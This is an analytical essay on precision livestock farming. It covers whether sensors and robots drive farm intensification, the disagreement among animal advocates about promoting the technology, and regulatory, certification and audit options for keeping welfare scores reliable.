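A farm can use better health in two ways. Suppose monitoring cuts mortality in a broiler house from 5% to 4%. The farmer could keep the same number of birds and lose fewer, or add birds until mortality is back at 5%. In *Why Promoting Precision Livestock Farming (PLF) is a Strategic Mistake*, the animal advocate Tucker-Davis (2025) argues that antibiotics led to more crowding because they controlled disease well enough for farms to keep animals closer together. Denmark's rules already allow broiler farms with good inspection results to keep more birds per square metre than others. Dawkins writes that nobody yet knows whether smart farming will deliver its promised benefits on commercial farms.

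People who agree on all the facts may still disagree about a tightly controlled barn. Werkheiser argues that disputes over PLF sometimes arise because people define welfare differently, for example as health or as natural behaviour.

*The Next Revolution in Animal Agriculture*, by Constance Li, co-founder of a non-profit for farmed animals, gives a more mixed assessment. At an industry summit in March 2024, Li found the business much weaker than she had expected. Investors there reported that venture capital for agricultural technology had fallen from over $50 billion in 2021 to $15 billion in 2023. American pig farmers lost an average of $31.57 per pig in 2023, which left them little to spend on equipment. In a poll of Midwestern farmers, cost was the biggest concern about precision livestock farming, followed by data privacy.

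These barriers matter least to the largest producers, so Li still expects the technology to spread, with no guarantee that animals will benefit. She thinks buyers and certifiers can influence the outcome, and gives an example from British dairy farming. Male dairy calves are worth little, and farms used to kill many of them within days of birth. In 2021 Red Tractor, a certification scheme that covers 95% of British milk, stopped its farms from routinely killing them. An investor told Li that sales of sexed semen, which produces mostly female calves and had been on the market since the 1990s, then rose steeply. Sexed semen now makes up 75% of British dairy semen sales, and the number of calves killed on farms has fallen every year.

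### Do farms grow because they automate?

Large farms are more likely to have sensors, as the survey of Cremona dairy farms found. Tuyttens and colleagues cite another study in which herd size was a leading predictor of adoption. They also cite a study in which farms with sensors in conventional milking parlours used less labour per cow than farms without them.

These comparisons don't show which came first. A €20,000 system costs €200 per cow in a herd of 100 but €20 in a herd of 1,000, so large farms would buy more sensors even if sensors never made a farm grow. Large farms also tend to use less labour per cow for other reasons. An ambitious farmer with a child who wants to take over might both expand and buy new equipment.

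Following farms over time gives better evidence. Researchers analysed the accounts of 320 Norwegian dairy farms from 2013 to 2019, 47 of which installed a milking robot during that period. They estimated how these 47 would have developed without a robot by using farms that had none but had previously developed in a similar way. The robots were associated with an average increase of 8.7 cows per farm, about 30% of the 29 cows these farms had beforehand.

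Average labour on these farms fell by about a quarter, from 137 to 103 hours per cow per year. Multiplying average labour by average herd size gives roughly 4,000 hours per farm per year before the robot and 3,900 after. So the farmers seem to have used nearly all of the time they saved to keep more cows, as Tuyttens and colleagues feared. Much of the time lost per cow was probably spent on milking, and a smaller part may have been spent checking her health.

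The researchers could not tell whether the robots led farmers to expand or whether farmers bought robots because they already planned to. Interviews on 26 other Norwegian farms suggest that expansion was often a way to pay for the robot. The farmers mostly wanted flexible hours and less physical work, and none said they bought a robot to increase profits. But a robot usually came with a new or renovated barn, and the farmers needed to sell more milk to afford the investment. Their milk quotas, which set how much each farm may produce, grew by an average of 79%.

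Norway's average herd nearly doubled between 2000 and 2018, from 14.4 to 27.9 cows, after growing by fewer than four cows in the previous 20 years. Robots can't explain all of this growth. The government also made it easier for farms to buy and rent quotas. From 2004, a welfare rule banned new barns with tethered cows, so farmers who needed a new barn had to change how they kept their cows anyway.

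Cameras and collars probably encourage farms to expand less than robots do. A milking robot can handle 60 to 70 cows, more than twice the average Norwegian herd, so a small farm that buys one has a lot of spare capacity. In Canada, where farms were already larger, the median herd grew only from 77 to 85 cows after farms installed robots. A camera above a parlour exit doesn't require a new barn or add milking capacity, but it might still encourage expansion if it let one person look after more animals.

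Researchers could use the M&S rollout of lameness cameras to study whether monitoring leads to more intensive farming. Since all 46 of M&S's dairy farms are getting the system, the results would not be limited to farmers who chose it because they were planning to expand. Researchers could compare herd size, staff hours and time at pasture on these farms before and after the rollout, and do the same for similar farms that supply other retailers. For pigs and chickens, stocking density would be just as important, but there appears to be no before-and-after study of it on farms that adopted welfare sensors.

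### Pigs on 26 floors

Critics of PLF often point to China's multi-storey pig farms. The best known, in Ezhou, Hubei province, belongs to a company whose major shareholder makes cement. According to Sixth Tone (2022), the plan was for two 26-storey buildings, each with 400,000 square metres of floor space, automated feeding machines, and air filtration and disinfection systems. Pig Progress' *Under construction* reports a cost of about 4 billion yuan (€570 million) and lists labour efficiency among the project's selling points.

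The first 3,700 breeding pigs arrived in the autumn of 2022 after an 800-kilometre journey. Lu writes in *Sties in the sky* that they went through three rounds of disinfection before riding up in lifts that held about 60 pigs each. Farm Policy News quotes a New York Times report that conveyor belts carry feed to tanks on the top floor, and the feed then flows down to troughs that adjust the pigs' meals to their stage of life, weight and health.

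Reports differ on the farm's capacity. Lu gives 600,000 pigs a year for the first building, which is consistent with the New York Times figure of 1.2 million for both. *China’s 26-Storey Pig Skyscraper Ready To Slaughter 1 Million Pigs A Year* attributes the 1.2 million to a single building, probably by mistake. These are planned capacities from around the time the farm opened, so they don't show how many pigs it has produced since.

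The multi-storey pig farm in Ezhou shows that automated feeding can accompany intensive farming on an enormous scale, but it is much weaker evidence that monitoring caused that scale. China eats about half of the world's pork, and housing pigs on many floors saves land, which could also explain the farm's size. Judging whether the pigs fare worse there would require their injury and death rates, the space they have, and the same figures for the farms where they would otherwise have lived.

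### Does cheaper production mean more animals?

Monitoring could increase the number of animals on farms even if it improved the average animal's life. Tuyttens and colleagues argue that more efficient production makes animal products affordable to more people, and Tucker-Davis expects the same. A related effect is the Jevons paradox, in which using a resource more efficiently increases its total use.

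Whether monitoring leads to more intensive farming depends on what it saves. Suppose a 1% fall in the price of chicken increases sales by 0.7%, and farms pass on all their savings to shoppers. If monitoring cuts labour enough to make chicken 5% cheaper, people will buy about 3.5% more, and farms will raise about 3.5% more birds. But if it makes chicken 5% cheaper by producing 5% more meat from each chick, for example because fewer birds die, farms will need about 1.5% fewer chicks to meet the higher demand. The effects would be smaller in practice, because farm costs are only part of the shop price.

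Farms can become more intensive while the number of animals falls, as happened in Norway. Quotas and a mainly domestic market kept Norwegian milk production stable at around 1.5 billion litres a year. Because each cow gave more milk, the country needed about 30% fewer cows in 2017 than in 2000. The result could be very different in a country that exports freely and has no quotas.

Which animals people eat could matter more than the overall price of meat. Zachary Brown, another advocate, predicts in a reply to Tucker-Davis that PLF will help farms with small animals most, because workers could never check tens of thousands of chickens one by one. If chicken became cheaper relative to beef and people switched, the number of farmed animals would rise sharply, since it takes more than a hundred chickens to replace the meat from one cow. Li expects PLF to help farms with larger animals more, at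 least for now, because individual chickens are worth little and are hard to monitor. Government compensation for flocks lost to bird flu also weakens American poultry farmers' incentive to pay for early detection. Current products fit Li's account better, but that could change if cameras become cheaper and more capable.

Tuyttens and colleagues also worry that eating more meat will make people care less about animals. They describe an experiment in which participants ate either a meat snack or a plant-based one and then answered a survey. Those who had eaten meat rated cows as less deserving of moral concern. But an effect measured a few minutes after one snack is weak evidence of what years of slightly cheaper meat would do.

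### Oppose it or shape it?

Animal advocates disagree about whether to promote PLF. Tucker-Davis argues that promoting it helps factory farming survive, drives smaller farms out of business, and takes talent and money away from alternatives such as plant-based and cultivated meat. Tucker-Davis also argues that it shifts public debate from whether to have factory farms to how to run them. Undark's *AI Won't Fix Animal Agriculture* also objects that these tools won't move the world toward plant-based diets.

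Tucker-Davis concludes that even with optimistic assumptions about each animal's welfare, PLF would be harmful overall because it would increase the number of animals and prolong the industry. The post gives no figures for either effect, although the conclusion depends on their size. Suppose that 1,000 animals each have a life rated at −10, where anything below zero is worse than no life at all, for a total of −10,000. With 5% more animals because of monitoring, the total improves to −9,450 if each life improves to −9, but worsens to −10,185 if each life improves only to −9.7.

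Advocates who replied to the post questioned other parts of the argument. Thom Norman thought PLF was probably coming "whether we like it or not". He wanted some groups to campaign against it while others worked with developers and regulators to build in welfare protections early. He also worried that a ban in one country might only lead to cheaper imports from another. Tucker-Davis agreed that PLF is likely to arrive and that ignoring it would be a mistake, but wanted advocates to work with governments to restrict the technology, not with the companies that make it.

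Aidan Alexander questioned the assumption that factory farming can't be fixed. He argued that if farms could give animals lives worth living, making those farms last longer would not necessarily be bad. Tucker-Davis answered that killing an animal is itself a serious harm, and that a farm with enough space, autonomy and individual care would no longer be a factory farm. The second point is partly about definitions, and it does not settle whether monitoring could help a farm make that change. Alexander agreed that it would be naive to expect companies to give up profit for welfare.

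Vasco Grilo thought that PLF was too broad a category to simply support or oppose, and suggested that advocates promote tracking welfare indicators beyond those farms need for cutting costs. This suggestion may be closer to Tucker-Davis's position than it seems. Tucker-Davis judges a reform by whether it makes the industry more or less profitable, and supports cage-free rules partly because they raise costs. A requirement to detect and treat keel fractures in hens would probably raise costs too, so it could meet that criterion even though it uses the same cameras as other PLF.

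## What rules could keep the scores reliable?

The most useful rules would set a fixed threshold for any score that earns money, require people to check a random sample of animals, and limit the benefits of a good score. The law currently requires little of this. In the United States, a company can sell a welfare monitor without first showing a regulator that it works. The EU plans to use welfare indicators more widely but has no general test for the devices that might measure them.

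### The law in late 2026

American law counts a product as a medical device if its maker intends it for diagnosing disease or other conditions "in man or other animals". A camera sold to detect lameness would seem to fit that definition, though a general comfort score might not. But animal devices need no approval before sale, according to *How FDA Regulates Animal Devices*, from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). Companies that make only animal devices don't have to register, list their products or report problems after sale. They are still responsible for ensuring that their devices are safe, effective and properly labelled, and the FDA can act against misbranded or adulterated ones.

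Animal drugs need FDA approval, so a company must show the agency that a painkiller for lame cows is safe and effective before selling it. It doesn't have to do this for a camera meant to detect lame cows. Because there is no device register and reports aren't compulsory, the agency relies heavily on vets and farmers to notice when a device fails, but farmers can't easily notice lame cows that a camera has missed.

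The EU's medical-device regulation covers only devices for people, and the EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, is also mainly about people. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes hiring, credit and policing but not livestock monitoring, so the strictest duties on testing and record-keeping don't apply to an ordinary lameness camera. Earlier ethical guidance did mention animals. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch quote a 2019 proposal by an EU working group that AI systems "should take into account the environment, including other living beings", but they consider it too broad to limit anything a farm might do.

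Sweden has a precedent for advance checks. According to the County Administrative Board's *Animal stables*, officials compare plans for larger animal buildings with welfare law before construction. This check covers housing, so a camera inside the building could still be inaccurate.

EU welfare law relies mostly on standards for housing and care and on regular inspection by people. Pastorelli and colleagues explain that farmers must comply with the directives on calves, pigs and farmed animals in general to receive certain farm subsidies. The Commission's 13 welfare indicators are instead meant to evaluate practices and policies across member states. Broiler law is a partial exception because inspection results can affect how many birds a farm may keep, as under the Danish footpad rules.

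Animal-based measures may soon matter more. In its *EU strategy on livestock* (2026), the European Commission promises a proposal for laying hens and broilers by the end of 2026 that will include "practical on-farm welfare indicators". On its *End the Cage Age* page, it promises the same for pigs by the middle of 2027. Olivér Várhelyi, the commissioner responsible, has spoken of an approach "based more on outcomes", according to The Brussels Times' *Animal welfare*. In the passages announcing the indicators, the Commission doesn't define them or say whether sensors may measure them.

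The timetable is uncertain too. FarmingUK's *EU egg producers could have until 2040 to abandon cages* (2026) reports that the Commission is expected to present the poultry proposal on 9 December and that the leaked draft may still change. Yet the revision is not in the Commission's work programme for 2027, according to the European Institute for Animal Law & Policy's *EU Court Orders European Commission to Clarify Its Intentions on Cage-Free Reform* (2026). On 25 November the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had failed in its duty by not updating its timetable for a cage ban, which it had promised to propose by the end of 2023. The Commission must now publish a new timetable, but only for as long as it still intends to act, and the court did not order a ban.

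Farmers may be paid for welfare results before anyone has agreed how to test the devices. In the same livestock strategy, the European Commission supports wider use of sensors and describes a voluntary "sustainability compass" that farmers could use to join contracts rewarding better welfare. British farms could also be affected. Adams explains in *EU publishes livestock strategy* that a proposed agreement would align the UK with some EU rules on animal welfare and official controls, but that many of the strategy's actions are ambitions rather than firm commitments.

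### Certification and liability

Tuyttens and colleagues have proposed certification before sale and liability for vendors. Certification would directly address the shortage of published tests on new herds. It would work best if each certificate named a use as well as a product, because a camera can be good enough to help a farmer choose which feet to lift and still be a poor way to compare farms. The share of cows that it flags in a herd is:

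reported rate = (sensitivity × true rate) + (1 − specificity) × (1 − true rate)

On British farms, CattleEye's camera had a sensitivity of 53% and a specificity of 74% for severe foot lesions. At that accuracy, it would flag 28.7% of cows in a herd where 10% have such lesions and 31.4% in a herd where 20% do, a difference of less than three percentage points. If better lighting raised specificity to 77% in the second herd, the camera would flag 29.0% of cows there, almost the same rate as in the first. A regulator could reasonably certify this camera for drawing up a hoof trimmer's list but not for awarding bonuses.

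A certificate also goes out of date when the company updates its software, so someone has to pay for repeat tests. If a proper test cost £200,000, that would be £20 per farm for a company with 10,000 customers but £2,000 for one with 100. Certification could therefore leave the market to a few large companies and discourage products for neglected animals such as piglets. *AI for One Welfare* suggests that governments could pay for better welfare centrally, much as they already subsidise animal farming. Some of that money could go to testing.

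Liability would give companies a reason to keep their products working after certification. But it is hard to show that a camera caused a cow to limp for an extra month when the farmer, the floor and the hoof trimmer may all have contributed. A company that had to pay for missed cows but not for false alerts would also set its threshold very low, which would lengthen the list of cows to check. The Kentucky farmers were already less likely to check a cow when the list was long, so this could leave more lame cows unexamined.

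A simpler rule would make companies liable for the accuracy they advertise. If a company advertised a sensitivity of 85% and an independent test on customers' farms found 50%, it would owe those customers a refund. Exaggeration would then cost companies money, though refunds wouldn't help the cows that the camera had already missed.

### Density, disclosure and the duty to act

Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch reject a ban on AI in farming because they think nobody could enforce it. Lawmakers would have to distinguish AI-assisted farming from farming with ordinary computers, which increasingly run AI products. Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch also distrust general ethical codes, citing a review of 22 sets of AI guidelines which concluded that AI ethics mostly serves as marketing. They instead propose four principles specific to farming.

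One rule is that companies must not use advances in AI as a reason to raise maximum stocking densities, and that AI must not lead to a shift towards cages. A company's reasons are hard to prove, since it can give another explanation for adding birds. A fixed limit on density avoids that problem, and an inspector can check it without any sensor. It also makes errors in a welfare score less harmful, because a farm can't use an inflated score to crowd its animals. However, a fixed limit weakens the incentive to care for the animals well. Danish farmers may have looked after their litter partly because good results let them keep more birds, though a cash bonus could reward them without the crowding.

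Their disclosure principle would give the public free access to data on which problems the systems detect, how many, and what companies do about them. This would expose a company that ignored its own alerts, but the raw numbers could mislead. Suppose two farms each have 100 lame cows. The first detects 80 and treats 70, while the second detects 30 and treats them all. The second would publish fewer cases and a perfect treatment rate, despite treating fewer than half as many cows. Readers would need to know each system's sensitivity, measured by someone other than the farm, and how many animals the system failed to score.

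Simoneau-Gilbert and Birch would also hold companies accountable for problems that their systems detect but nobody investigates or treats, and forbid them to lower a detector's sensitivity to reduce false alarms. These rules address the risk that companies will adjust detectors to miss problems that are unprofitable to treat. But checking every alert would be a lot of work. The Kentucky system produced about 16 alerts per farm per day, which would take about 80 minutes to check at five minutes each. A duty to check only repeated or high-scoring alerts would be easier to meet.

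A farmer without a monitor has no record of ignored alerts, so this kind of liability could discourage farmers from installing one. There appears to be no study of how often this happens. In the poll of Midwestern farmers that Li describes, data privacy ranked second to cost among their concerns, which is at least consistent with this effect. Regulators could reduce the advantage of having no monitor by holding every farm responsible for any untreated lame cows an inspector finds, whether or not the farm has a camera. They could also give farms with monitors a few days to treat a new case before it counts against them.

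The remaining principle is that farmers should keep the decisions they now control. It would let a stockperson override a manager's remote settings to turn up the fans. But many farmers also choose their own alert thresholds, so this principle conflicts with the ban on lowering sensitivity.

Two thresholds would resolve most of the conflict. An outside body would fix one for the published score, and the farmer would adjust the other to produce a manageable list of cows to check. Each farm could then match its list to the hoof trimmer's visits without changing its official lameness rate. The system would need to keep the underlying scores so that an auditor could apply the official threshold later.

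### Who should design the score?

Foris and colleagues argue in *AI for One Welfare* that animal welfare scientists should help develop these tools and regulate AI. They expect purely commercial developers to spread unvalidated measures and focus on productivity. They also see risks if animal protection groups lead the work, including untested measures of emotion, tools that don't suit real farms, and expensive niche products.

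Welfare scientists could help most with choosing the reference standard and deciding how to combine indicators. Foris and colleagues point out that every indicator has its own error, that these errors accumulate when software combines the indicators, and that nobody has settled how much weight each indicator should get.

Expertise doesn't guarantee a good measure. If Browning and Veit are right about cortisol, welfare scientists spent years relying too heavily on a narrow proxy. Some also work closely with the companies whose products they test. Involving welfare scientists would make design flaws less likely, but a farm could still game a well-designed score.

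### Audits that farms can't prepare for

*Building Less Flawed Metrics* (Manheim, 2020) describes ways to make metrics harder to game, including using several measures, randomisation, secrecy, and choosing the measure after the event. A supermarket could collect camera scores, lesion records, body condition and a test of cows' fear of people throughout the year, then pick two of them at random in December to set the bonus. A farm that had improved only its camera score would risk missing the bonus.

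These methods have drawbacks. Manheim notes that secrecy can undermine trust and that delayed rewards may motivate people less than immediate feedback. A farmer who had spent £50,000 on better floors would have good reason to be angry if the draw picked body condition and fear of people as the measures to score. Randomly choosing which farms to inspect seems fairer, because every farm knows the standard and only the date is a surprise.

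Random inspections deter gaming when the expected penalty is larger than the gain:

expected penalty = chance of an inspection × chance that it finds the problem × fine

Suppose hiding lame cows earns a farm £2,000 a year and an inspection would uncover it 80% of the time. If inspectors visit one farm in ten each year, the fine has to exceed £25,000 to make hiding them unprofitable. If they visit half the farms, it only has to exceed £5,000. Smaller fines and more frequent visits would probably be better, since vets often disagree about lameness and one mistaken judgement shouldn't ruin a farm.

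Inspectors should choose animals from the herd register, not from the camera's records. In the earlier example of a 200-cow farm that hid 20 lame cows from the camera, any five unscored cows an inspector examined would be lame. An honest farm may also have unscored lame cows in its hospital pen, but it could show that staff were treating them. Inspectors should also lift the feet of at least some cows, because even vets miss many severe lesions when they judge only by gait.

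Manheim also recommends imagining how people might game a measure before adopting it. Experienced stockpeople would be useful here because they know, for example, how cows could be led out of the parlour without passing the camera.

The body that sets the official threshold should have no stake in the result. That rules out the farm and a camera company whose customers want good scores. A retailer is better in some ways because it can refuse to buy the milk, but it may want to advertise healthy cows. Manheim's checklist for metrics covers manipulation by administrators as well as participants. A public authority or an independent certifier would have less reason to manipulate the system, provided the farms it approves don't choose and pay it.

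### Who holds the data?

There appears to be no survey of who looks at welfare data in practice, but the products give some idea. With CattleEye and SoundTalks, the recordings go to the company and the farmer gets back scores and alerts. Nedap's camera processes images on the farm. A retailer may see the scores too, as M&S does.

Buller and colleagues see advantages in sharing more of this information. Combined welfare indicators could pass from farm to slaughterhouse to retailer as quality control, and continuous records could cover an animal's whole life. They also list data ownership among the problems that PLF creates. For example, a buyer with access to a farm's records might use them to negotiate a lower price, so a farmer could reasonably share a yearly lameness rate but not every alert.

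Farmers benefit more from being able to access and share their data than from owning them. The EU's Data Act, which has applied since September 2025, gives users of connected devices the right to access and share the data those devices generate. The right covers raw readings, such as the movements recorded by a collar, but generally not what the company's own algorithms infer from them. A farmer may be able to take the readings to a rival company but have no right to the formula that turned them into a health score. Foris and colleagues warn that proprietary algorithms could also restrict public authorities' access.

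An auditor can test software without seeing its code. The auditor would film several hundred cows, have people lift the cows' feet and record any lesions, then run the films through the software and compare its scores with the records. Repeating the test after every update would show whether the scores had shifted. The auditor would have to keep the films secret and replace some regularly, because a company that obtained them could tune its software to pass.
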